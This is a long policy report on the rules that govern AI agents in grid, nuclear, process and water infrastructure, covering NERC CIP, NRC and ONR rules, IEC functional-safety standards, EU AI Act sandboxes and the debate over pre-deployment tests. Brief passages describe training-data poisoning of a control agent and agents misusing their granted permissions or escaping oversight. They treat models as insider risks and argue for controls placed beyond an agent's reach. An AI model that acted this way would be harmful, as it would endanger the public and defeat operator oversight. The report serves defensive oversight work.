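CIP-004 generally requires a utility to train each person and check seven years of their criminal record before granting access to the more important control systems. A utility can't run that check on an agent, but it could treat the agent as software and check the people who manage it. However, Ampyx Cyber also asks where an agent might inherit a user's privileges or gain more. For example, if an agent works through an operator's account, a command the operator never saw may be logged under the operator's name.

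The rules are an even greater obstacle for models that run on a supplier's servers. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the existing standards assume the utility owns and controls the hardware. If a cloud-based model could operate breakers, the utility might have to prove that the supplier's data centre met requirements on locks, staff and software patches. A utility that ran a downloadable model on its own machines would avoid this problem, but it would still have to follow the rules on access and testing.

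Under existing rules, a utility can send data to the cloud more easily than it can accept commands from it. According to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, a revision of CIP-004 that took effect in January 2024 removed three provisions that had unintentionally kept protected system information out of the cloud. A cloud-based agent can therefore study this information and advise staff, if the utility controls access to the information. FERC's auditors still see a risk in cloud services, which Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) lists among the matters the auditors told utilities to evaluate.

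NERC is working on an alternative set of standards, the "100-series", under which a utility would show that it meets security objectives instead of following rules tied to its own hardware. NERC aims to complete them by the end of 2027. Morgan Lewis expects that utilities may need new contract terms, including a right to know about suppliers' changes. Such a right could close the gap Ampyx Cyber describes if it covered model updates.

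NERC also requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. An agent cannot hold a certificate, so it cannot replace the person at the desk. But the rule does not require a person to make every adjustment, and control centres have for decades used automatic programs to change power stations' output every few seconds. An agent could in principle take over a similar routine task while a certified operator stayed responsible.

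Grid operators have so far described a more modest role for AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a way to give operators insights and recommendations.

### What NERC and FERC have said about AI

The CIP standards contain nothing for or against AI, according to a post on Energy Central. This is consistent with FERC's description of the standards as results-based, with the choice of technology left to the utility. Utilities therefore need no special permission to use an agent, but they also have no official explanation of how to make one comply.

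NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) looked for new risks, including AI, that the standards don't cover. In one hypothetical scenario, attackers corrupt the training data of an autonomous system that monitors voltage, and the system then switches transformer settings back and forth until customers lose power. But the roadmap's recommendations concern stronger logins, encrypted communications and cloud services, and none would set rules for AI agents.

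Industry did not push for such rules. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks in NERC's survey. The ranking is weak evidence because the scores were close together, 43 of the 88 responses showed fatigue with the number of risks, and NERC sent out the survey in July 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.

Most operational technology (OT) on the bulk power system now falls outside the medium- and high-impact rules. NERC attributes this to the growth of smaller plants and to outside companies that operate equipment remotely. This matters for agents because one agent could control many small solar plants at once without any single plant reaching the threshold for strict rules.

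### Nuclear power

Nuclear plants have their own cyber rules and are largely exempt from the CIP standards. In the United States, a plant's owner must check each proposed change against the criteria in the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. If the change could more than minimally increase the likelihood that a safety system malfunctions, or could create a new type of accident, the owner must first get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An agent that adjusted a reactor's cooling would be much harder to introduce without a review than the document-search tool at Diablo Canyon, which does not change the reactor's systems.

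Safety-related software must also go through a strict process of specification, independent verification, version control and testing. A general-purpose LLM could hardly pass this process, because nobody specified its behaviour in advance and the plant's owner cannot trace an answer back to a requirement.

Another US rule allows only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Other people may use equipment that affects the power indirectly, but only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. Reactors also have automatic controls, which the NRC has reviewed as part of the plant's design. It is less clear how the rule applies to an agent that acts with human approval. If an operator clicks "confirm" and the agent sends the command, a lawyer could argue that either of them manipulated the control.

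In a 2024 analysis, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked the agency's regulations and guidance for possible gaps in how they cover AI. Their slides list eight categories of gaps, including "implied manual actions", where the text assumes that a person does the work, and initial test programmes that may leave out AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the staff judged the guidance on safety-related software adequate for AI, though it may need additions. In radiation safety, an LLM could track regulations and write reports, but the guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks.

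An NRC data scientist summed up the analysis by saying that the regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). In May 2026, the agency still lacked an inventory of how plants use AI or plan to. It was looking for a contractor to make one and to compare the cyber risks with its existing guide, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026). The rules may also change, because a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months.

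Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and expects each plant's operator to show how it meets them. Under the site licence, the operator grades every modification by its importance to safety, and ONR can require its own agreement before the operator makes the most important ones. For software in a safety system, the developers must show that they followed good practice at every stage, and people independent of them must then check the finished product, which can include statistical testing. Thousands of successful sandbox trials could contribute to the independent check, but they could not by themselves make up for a lack of development records that meet nuclear standards.

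ONR, the NRC and Canada's nuclear regulator published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. MeriTalk reports that they called for continuous monitoring, a modular approach, reliable data and clear documentation. They also described AI's rapid pace as "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. The paper offers principles and sets no new legal requirements.

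Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a later joint exercise by regulators, in which experts prepared a mock safety and security case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. They started with monitoring, where a person still decides whether to act on the AI's output. The case for an agent that controlled equipment would be much harder to make.

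### Refineries, chemical plants and gas plants

The process industries follow IEC 61511, which applies the general standard IEC 61508 to their safety instrumented systems. Neither standard is law, but regulators such as Britain's HSE use them as a benchmark for good practice.

A plant's engineers first identify hazards, such as too much pressure in a vessel. They decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, which determines its safety integrity level (SIL), and then specify, design and test the function. Once the plant is running, they test the function again at regular intervals. Before modifying it, they must analyse the effects and obtain authorisation, and afterwards they must repeat the affected tests.

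These steps suit software with few possible behaviours. IEC 61511 covers safety programs written in restricted languages, such as ladder logic. Software written in a general-purpose programming language has to meet the more detailed software requirements of IEC 61508, and a neural network would have to meet them too.

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of software techniques. The entry refers to AI that helps a running system recover from faults. The standard gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A designer can still use the technique after justifying it and getting the safety assessor's agreement.

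This entry does not cover a neural network that estimates a temperature, for example, though engineers sometimes cite it as a rule against all AI. The rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle because it requires a designer to specify what the software must do and show that it does exactly that, and nobody knows how to do this for an LLM.

Newer documents have not removed the obstacle. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it. Simple models that existing methods can verify may be suitable for a safety function. Engineers have no accepted way to show that the least understood kind, which would include today's LLMs, is safe enough. The report also describes AI that works outside the safety function and cannot interfere with it, which is a much easier role for an agent to fill. Standards bodies have been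 preparing a technical specification to follow the report and a third edition of IEC 61508.

The standards leave operators a lot of freedom outside the safety functions. The reinforcement-learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant adjust the process by themselves, while the existing system keeps its safety functions. IEC 61511 allows this if the safety system is sufficiently independent and ordinary control software cannot change the safety system's program. A process plant can therefore let an agent act alone in its ordinary control system. The owner of an American reactor would need a licensed operator or a reviewed design to do something comparable.

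As with the relay on the solar line, the agent can still affect safety by triggering the protection more often. Suppose engineers expected the pressure in a vessel to reach its limit once in ten years. If an agent saves energy by running closer to the limit and triggers the safety valve every month, accidents become 120 times as frequent, even though the agent has not changed the safety system.

Engineers at a plant should repeat the hazard analysis before giving an agent control. In the United States, workplace safety rules require a written procedure for changes to technology, equipment and operating methods at sites with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. Those rules would normally cover such an agent, even though they do not mention AI.

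### What the rules protect against

Many of these rules followed accidents. American grid reliability standards were voluntary in August 2003, when the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working. The operators did not notice for more than an hour, while power lines failed one after another. The blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards.

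An agent could fail unnoticed in the same way. If operators relied on it to review alarms and it stopped reporting some of them, the screen might look normal. A certified operator who can work without the agent is more likely to notice, which is a reason to keep that rule even if agents become very reliable.

Evidence from industrial plants also supports strict control of changes. Changes made after the system entered service were the primary cause of about a fifth of the 34 control-system incidents in the British study mentioned earlier. A plant that treated a new model version as a routine update would run a risk that engineers already know from simpler software.

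This evidence shows why regulators wrote the rules, but not how many accidents the rules have prevented. Nobody can know how many would have happened over the past 20 years under voluntary standards. Audits provide only indirect evidence. FERC's staff found that most of the processes they examined in 2025 met the CIP requirements, but a utility can meet every requirement and still have an agent that gives bad advice.

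### What the rules cost

Paperwork is the easiest cost to measure. PolicyRisk reports FERC's estimate that reporting and record-keeping for a group of CIP standards takes companies 833,369 hours and $64.4 million a year. That is little compared with the roughly $500 billion Americans spend on electricity each year, but the estimate leaves out the cost of security equipment and the value of useful tools that utilities never installed.

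Texas A&M University's *Interviews reveal insights into 15 years of NERC CIP cybersecurity standards* (2025) describes an interview study of people who work with the standards. The study found successful practices, but also problems that regulators should address, including burdensome documents, inconsistent audits and a drafting process so slow that guidance was out of date when it arrived. NERC submitted CIP-010-5 to FERC in July 2024, for example, and it becomes mandatory almost four years later. Suppliers may replace an AI model several times in that period.

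Waiting for guidance can also reduce security. In a hypothetical example in NERC's roadmap, a utility cancels a cloud-based security tool while it waits for guidance, and attackers then stay in its network for more than 200 days. NERC gives no real case, but it acknowledges that cloud tools can help staff detect attacks and recover faster. An agent that watches for intruders might face the same delay as one that operates breakers, although a mistake by the monitoring agent would usually do less damage.

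In nuclear power, regulators can take years to approve even conventional software. Duke Energy asked the NRC in January 2008 for permission to install digital protection systems at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, and the NRC agreed two years later. Those systems ran fixed programs, whereas a review of an agent would also have to address questions the NRC has not yet settled.

It is hard to tell how much the rules explain why language-model agents mostly work in offices and give advice. Diablo Canyon's AI tool searches documents, and the California ISO's agents leave the final decision to people, which is consistent with the CIP and nuclear rules. But human dispatchers also make the decisions when they work with the virtual dispatcher Qihang in the Chinese city of Jiaxing, where neither NERC nor the NRC has authority. China has its own rules, so this comparison doesn't show what operators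 would do without any. Still, operators have other reasons for caution that would remain if regulators relaxed every rule, including slow responses and errors in electrical calculations.

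## What does the EU AI Act require, and what do regulatory sandboxes allow?

In the European Union, operators also have to follow the AI Act of 2024. Most of its duties concern systems it classifies as high-risk, which include some infrastructure agents. Suppliers of these agents will have to test them before use, but the Act does not require them to do so in a sandbox. It separately provides for regulatory sandboxes, which an authority supervises.

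The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Requirement | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
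| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A regulatory sandbox in operation for every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

An infrastructure agent in service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption may be short for an agent based on a language model, because its supplier will probably replace the model within a year or two. A new model could well count as a significant change, but the Act does not settle the question.

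### When an agent counts as high-risk

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems meant as safety components in running essential digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, gas, heat or water. Railways and aviation are not on this list, but McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that AI built into regulated rail and aviation products can be high-risk on other grounds.

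Under the amended definition, a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the second condition can cover systems that seem at first unrelated to safety. The Omnibus excludes systems used only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

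The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow the high-risk class. To qualify, an AI system would have to protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a dangerous fault, limiting the damage or supervising another safety system. An agent that only looks for cyberattacks would not count. The system would also have to be meant for a company that a national government has formally identified as a critical entity. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

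The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

A company cannot take an agent out of the high-risk class by having a person approve its actions, because the classification depends on the agent's purpose. It also cannot avoid the classification by splitting one agent into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission would judge cooperating agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

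The table gives some of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
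| Water | Sensing pressure in a monitoring system | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance, with independent safety systems |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load or shutdowns | Warning a control centre of a likely outage |

The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart. The Commission exempts the warning system partly because it only gives the operator more information to act on, but it also says in its guidelines that human involvement does not change the classification. If a European grid operator used agents like the California ISO's, which review outage requests and watch critical outages, it could reasonably argue that they are high-risk or that they are not.

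### A maintenance planner and a pump controller

Suppose a water company that is a critical entity uses an agent to draft maintenance schedules. If engineers decide which pumps need work and the agent fits the jobs into a calendar, the agent is not high-risk because it only organises the work.

The answer is less clear if the agent reads vibration data and decides which pumps need an inspection. The draft guidelines treat this as a safety function if a missed inspection could directly lead to physical harm. But the gas pipeline tool in the table does similar work and is not high-risk, because the existing safety systems operate independently of it. The company's other precautions therefore matter. The agent is probably not high-risk if engineers still inspect every pump once a year, but it probably is if the company has dropped those inspections and relies on the agent.

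A second agent changes the pump settings, and its supplier sells it as a way to save money by pumping when electricity is cheap. A wrong setting could burst a water main, or let the pressure fall so far that dirty groundwater seeps into the pipes. If nothing else would prevent these failures, the agent is a safety component under the amended Act, even though its purpose of saving money sounds like optimisation.

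If relief valves and fixed limits in the pump controllers would prevent both accidents, the company has a good argument that the agent is not high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, companies should take such backups into account. The supplier's advertising matters too, because a system's purpose under the Act depends partly on promotional material. If the supplier also advertised the agent as a way to keep the pressure safe, the agent would probably be high-risk for that reason alone.

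This boundary usefully gives companies a reason to install independent protection. But the legal duty to test does not cover an agent outside the class, even if it makes thousands of decisions a day about a town's water.

### The duty to test before use

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service. Before testing, the provider must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

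Under Article 9, the provider can test the agent in a simulation, on a hardware rig or, under further conditions, on live infrastructure, and does not have to use a sandbox. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole law, shows that the Act regulates tests before a system goes on the market or into service only if they take place in real-world conditions. A utility can therefore run any number of isolated tests without asking an authority. For a high-risk agent, the provider must keep the test logs and signed reports in its technical documentation.

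This duty is stricter than the agencies' advice to do "sufficient testing", because the provider cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But the Act does not say what the mark should be. The provider of the solar agent might allow one unsafe approval in 1,000 decisions, or one in 100. The looser limit would take only a tenth as many trials without an unsafe approval to support.

Usually no outsider has to approve that choice. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve an independent assessment body. The provider of an infrastructure agent checks its own compliance, although an authority can later demand the documents and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

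The provider is often the agent's supplier, but a utility that builds an agent for its own use is a provider too. A utility also becomes a provider if it gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk task, such as controlling pumps without independent protection. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then share its documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the utility access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so utilities should read the terms before adapting an agent.

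### How a regulatory sandbox works under the Act

Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. National authorities run it. The company and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. For the pump agent, the plan might begin with tests on a simulated network and end with a trial at one pumping station.

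The authority then supervises the work and advises on risks and how to comply with the law. It can stop the tests if the company cannot adequately reduce a serious risk. At the end, it writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of what the company completed successfully. Other authorities and assessment bodies must take these documents "positively into account", but the documents are not a licence to operate.

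A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox. This protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. The company is still liable for damage under the ordinary rules. If the pump agent bursts a main and floods 20 cellars, the company may avoid a fine, but it has to compensate the owners.

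Article 58 requires the Commission to set common rules for matters such as applications, plans and exit reports. It also gives authorities up to three months to answer an application. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, a company that applies immediately might not get an answer until early November, which is a month before the high-risk duties begin.

Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data in a sandbox for certain public purposes, including energy sustainability and the resilience of critical infrastructure. This could help a utility test an agent on household smart-meter readings if anonymous or artificial data would not be good enough. The data must stay in an isolated environment, which is the closest the sandbox rules come to requiring a sandbox in the technical sense. The purpose of this isolation is to protect privacy rather than the infrastructure.

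The Omnibus also allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to open an EU-level sandbox, but sets no deadline. This sandbox can take agents whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except those that are high-risk under point 2 of Annex III. A model developer might therefore be able to enter its own maintenance planner if the planner only fills in a calendar, but a high-risk pump agent would have to use a national sandbox.

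### The conditions for live tests

A company can also test a high-risk agent on live infrastructure outside a regulatory sandbox, but Article 60 requires it to send a test plan to the national authority. Unless national law rules out approval by silence, the Act treats the plan as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, so a first trial on a town's water supply could begin without explicit approval.

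The other conditions are more demanding. The test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. This last requirement favours the small, reversible steps that engineers would choose anyway. For example, a utility can easily undo an increase in a solar plant's export limit, but not a burst water main.

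The company must report serious incidents and suspend the test if it cannot reduce the danger immediately. Under the Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident by itself only if it is "serious and irreversible". A blackout that lasts one afternoon might not qualify unless it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment.

Article 61 requires informed consent from the people who take part in a trial. It is written with individuals in mind, such as job applicants assessed by an AI system, and suits infrastructure poorly. For example, the Act does not say clearly whether the 5,000 households on a water main would count as participants in a water company's trial. If they do, the company would need consent from each of them, and one refusal could prevent the trial. If they do not, the company could run the trial without telling them. A company could use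 a regulatory sandbox to ask which interpretation is right.

Similarly, a lawyer could describe shadow mode as either a test in real-world conditions, because the data are live, or a simulation, because the agent's commands never reach the equipment.

### The British nuclear regulator's sandbox

Britain is outside the EU, but its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has run two regulatory sandboxes on AI. The first, in 2023, was a pilot with the Environment Agency. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes it as the first in nuclear regulation anywhere. According to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023), the pilot examined a robotically operated glovebox (a sealed box for handling hazardous material) and the use of AI to support or challenge claims about structural strength. Participants worked through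 a mock safety, security and environment case in a series of workshops.

The second project lasted seven months and ended with the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). Its partners, including the Sellafield nuclear site and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station, examined two uses of machine learning to interpret and sort images. Neither use involved an agent that plans its own actions. Before the project began, the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation* named X-ray images of welds and the sorting of nuclear waste as possible cases.

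ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would conflict with existing nuclear regulation, and concluded that Britain's goal-setting system suits AI. The main lessons concerned staff skills, methods of assurance and the safety case (the structured argument that an activity is safe enough). ONR added that an operator may need extra protective measures during commissioning and early operation, until the risks are better understood. This resembles the staged deployment that the cyber agencies recommend.

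These conclusions are cautious, and ONR was assessing its own project. It based them on discussions and on information from the partners, so they do not show how often either system would make a mistake in a plant. The report is also not a formal regulatory position. If one of the companies applies to use its system, a separate ONR team will judge the application independently. Under the EU Act, by contrast, authorities must give a favourable exit report some weight.

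ONR wants to move gradually from uses with little autonomy to more autonomous ones, and says the project encouraged companies to consider more ambitious ideas than they had first proposed. But the project took seven months and the time of four regulators to cover two image-sorting systems. At that pace, only a small share of infrastructure agents could go through such a process.

### What supervision adds to a technical test

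A regulatory sandbox is most useful for questions that engineers cannot answer by testing. An authority could tell the water company whether its relief valves keep the pump agent out of the high-risk class, or whether the company needs the households' consent. The answer would not bind a court, but a company that followed it in good faith would be protected from fines under the AI Act.

The authority can also examine the pass mark before the tests begin. This matters for infrastructure agents because their providers otherwise assess their own systems. An official might ask why one unsafe decision in 100 is acceptable, or insist on tests with misleading messages and broken sensors.

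If the solar agent's test line contains the wrong cable record, the agent will pass in a regulatory sandbox just as it would in the utility's own laboratory, because supervision does not make a poor simulation more accurate. To catch the error, the official would have to know enough about power lines to ask for independent measurements. National AI authorities cover fields as different as recruitment and road traffic, and may have few people with that knowledge unless the energy regulator takes part.

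An exit report is also less valuable for an infrastructure agent than for some other AI systems, because its use is in speeding up an independent assessment, which these agents do not normally need. The report could still help a provider that an authority later investigates, or a utility that is choosing a product. Other utilities may never see it, because the authority can publish it only if the provider agrees.

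## Should a passed sandbox test be a condition of going live?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the American grid rules make a passed sandbox test a general condition of putting an agent into service. Government advice leaves the choice to operators. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The American guidance of October is voluntary, though Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed on securing sandboxes for AI tests. Writers on the subject disagree about how much weight a test should carry, and most take one of four positions.

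### A test for every agent

Andy Bochman, who advises water utilities and previously worked at Idaho National Laboratory, comes closest to making a passed test a condition of going live. In *AI Guardrails #3*, he tells utilities not to put any AI system into production until they have stress-tested it under conditions meant to make it fail. He expects utilities to do this themselves, because neither the government nor the AI industry will do it for them.

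The best argument for testing every agent is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are harmless. An agent that only writes maintenance schedules can leave a worn pump uninspected. An agent's permissions can also grow. If someone gives a report-writing agent a login to the SCADA system to save time, a harmless agent quickly becomes dangerous, and a utility that never tested it has no record of how it behaves. A simple simulation also costs little in model fees.

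Requiring a test for every agent would use up scarce engineering time. If a utility's only engineer spends a week testing each of ten office agents, they have ten fewer weeks to test the agent that sets the pump pressure. The utility would probably end up using a quick test that every agent passes.

### A test only for agents that can affect equipment

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security company Dragos, wants operators to test AI as rigorously as they have always tested control systems. Lee doesn't say whether this includes office agents, but the comparison suggests that it applies to agents that work near the equipment. Some operators are already exploring agents for solar, wind and battery farms. Lee writes that boards and investors are pushing adoption, which puts pressure on testing schedules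 and reduces scrutiny of new suppliers.

A legal condition would help engineers resist that pressure. At present, an engineer who wants six more weeks of testing has to persuade the board, but if the law required a pass, the board would have to wait for one.

The difficulty is deciding what "affect" means. If the California ISO's reviewers trusted their advisory agents so much that they stopped checking the advice, the agents would in practice decide which lines to switch off.

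### More weight on limits during operation

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the best-known case for this position in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026). He argues that engineers can trace a fault in a conventional program to a piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings. A company therefore can't vouch for a model by inspecting it, and the supplier's assurances don't relieve the company of responsibility. He adds that using a second model to check the first can produce "nested black boxes".

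Nadella proposes treating the model like an employee who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. The company gives it an identity and few privileges, and records what it does. The controls on what it may do stay outside the model, where it can't change them. An authorised person must always be able to stop it in the middle of a task.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that several heads of software and security companies quickly supported the essay. Sabin also explains that isolation is not enough, because an agent needs outside tools and data to do its work and can misuse them without breaking out of a sandbox. The solar agent, for example, could push the voltage too high using only its normal permission to change export limits.

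Nadella wants companies to test the whole system continuously, including its response to failures and attacks. The disagreement is over whether a single pass at the start should decide whether an agent goes live. The strongest argument for Nadella's side is that rare failures take so many trials to detect that a simple relay is a better safeguard than ever more trials.

Operating limits have their own weaknesses. Runtime checks can approve unsafe actions when they rely on wrong records, as Xia and Rafy found. An emergency stop works only if stopping is safe. If an operator halts an agent after it disconnects one transformer but before it moves the load, the other transformer may overload. Nadella was writing about business systems, where a half-finished task rarely damages anything physical.

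### No active control for now

The International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, takes the strictest view. Bochman quotes its briefing on AI risks: "Generative AI is not permissible for autonomous control in high-consequence control systems." The society accepts generative AI in such systems if a person makes the final decision, but considers a language model's answers too variable for autonomous action.

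Supporters can add that waiting keeps more options open. A utility that begins with human approval can relax it later, when models and tests have improved, but it is harder to go back to human control once staff have forgotten how to run the plant. Bochman says that some water utilities can still operate manually for long periods, but that electricity companies have largely lost that ability.

Variation in an agent's actions is a weaker objection than it first appears. If any increase up to 500 kilowatts is safe, an agent can choose 350 one day and 400 the next without doing harm. The objection also doesn't apply to a reinforcement-learning agent that always picks the same action from the same readings. Human approval protects a plant only if the person approving has the time and information to notice a mistake.

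### Can small utilities afford the test?

Most American water systems are very small. CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article, counts about 450 large systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and some 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. It says about 80 per cent of water systems lack even basic cyber security. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that rural water systems are severely short of money and usually have no security experts on staff.

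A bill in the US Senate would provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Divided equally among all 50,000 water systems, that is $12,000 each per year for all security needs. There appear to be no published figures for what a realistic testbed would cost a utility, but $12,000 would pay an engineer for only a small part of a year.

The usual reply is that small utilities can share a test service. The Water Watch Center, a joint project of the National Rural Water Association and a group of volunteer hackers, pays companies to monitor rural utilities' networks. Geller reports that by November, three months after it opened, it was providing free help to utilities in 26 states. The centre looks for intruders and does not test AI, but a shared test service could work similarly.

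Utilities can share a test of the agent itself more easily than a test of how it works at each site. If a full test of a pump-scheduling agent costs $400,000 and the 400 utilities that use it split the bill, each would pay $1,000. But the shared test would use a typical water network, so it couldn't catch an error in one town's records, such as a closed valve listed as open. Each utility would still have to check its most important records and pressure limits, then run the agent in shadow mode.

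Relying on the supplier's own tests would be cheaper, but Idaho National Laboratory's workshop showed that many suppliers have no systematic way to do them. Bochman advises utilities to ask how the supplier trained the model, what happens when it fails and who is liable, and not to buy if the supplier can't answer. A town of 3,000 people has little power to insist on answers, so it would do better to buy jointly with other towns.

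Suppliers could also pay for the shared tests. Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI has enough momentum to withstand the added burden of measures that make it more resilient. Large AI companies may be able to absorb that burden, though they would probably pass some of the cost on to utilities.

A compulsory test would need a regulator with the power to impose it. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to strengthen water systems' cybersecurity under existing rules in 2023, but backed down after opposition from the sector and legal challenges. CyberScoop adds that many small systems fall outside the agency's authority. Congress would probably have to pass a new law. If that law required a test that small utilities couldn't afford, some staff might paste readings into a public chatbot and type its answers into the control system without any testing.

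### Would delay help attackers?

Iranian hackers attacked water systems in 12 American states in the summer of 2026. CyberScoop warns that AI systems can now plan, test and carry out attacks in cycles of minutes or even seconds. If a utility spends six months testing a defensive agent, only the attackers use AI during that time. Anthropic (2026) set up a programme to help defenders of operational technology who lack resources, offering them its models, on-site engineers and threat research. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in defenders using its models.

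On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued advice on using agents in defence. It encourages organisations to adopt agents, which it says could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. But, like the May guidance, it advises them to start with lower-risk tasks, widen an agent's autonomy gradually and require human approval for high-impact actions. It makes no exception for urgent defence work.

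Matching the amount of testing to the agent's risk is a good approach because one of the most useful first tasks is also fairly safe. An agent that reads a copy of the network traffic and alerts a person can start after a short trial. An agent that disconnects suspicious devices by itself needs much more testing, because it might cut off the controller that stops a reservoir from overflowing. An attacker could imitate an intrusion on that controller to make the agent disconnect it.

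Utilities can also improve their defences in other ways. After the summer attacks, federal agencies told water systems to disconnect OT from the internet where feasible and use stronger passwords. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. The figures come from Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and organisations that use it may be better protected in other ways too. Still, a utility with default passwords would probably gain more from changing them than from rushing an agent into service.

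### Would a pass create false confidence?

People may become less careful once an agent has a certificate. Engineers who inspect every pump once a year might stop because the maintenance agent passed its test, even though the test assumed the inspections would continue.

A narrow, temporary approval would reduce this risk. The solar agent's approval could be limited to one line, one model version and one set of tools. It might allow increases of up to 100 kilowatts at a time while the predicted voltage stays below 1.04. It could expire after a year or when the model changes. The operators would then know what the test had covered.

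Expiry might also lead a utility to postpone a security update to keep its approval. The rule could let staff install the update immediately but require them to return the agent to giving advice until it passes again. Renewal tests could also become routine, so testers should add new cases each time.

An expiry date has little effect if the utility can't operate without the agent. Lee asks what would happen if an AI application disappeared overnight because its supplier failed, and says operators must keep the ability to work without AI. Bochman proposes regular exercises, including a day without SCADA and eventually a month without AI. A regulator could make such an exercise a condition of renewal. The exercise would also show whether staff still had the skills to take over.

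### The risk of continuing without an agent

Operators make mistakes too. If they wrongly approve one in every 2,000 solar requests and the agent wrongly approves one in 5,000, then at 50 requests a day the agent would lengthen the average time between unsafe approvals from 40 days to 100. Keeping it out would make the line less safe. But if the same agent worked on 40 lines, a faulty update could cause mistakes on all of them in one afternoon, while 40 separate operators are much less likely to fail together. A utility should therefore compare how many unsafe approvals the agent and the operators could each make on their worst day, as well as their average rates.

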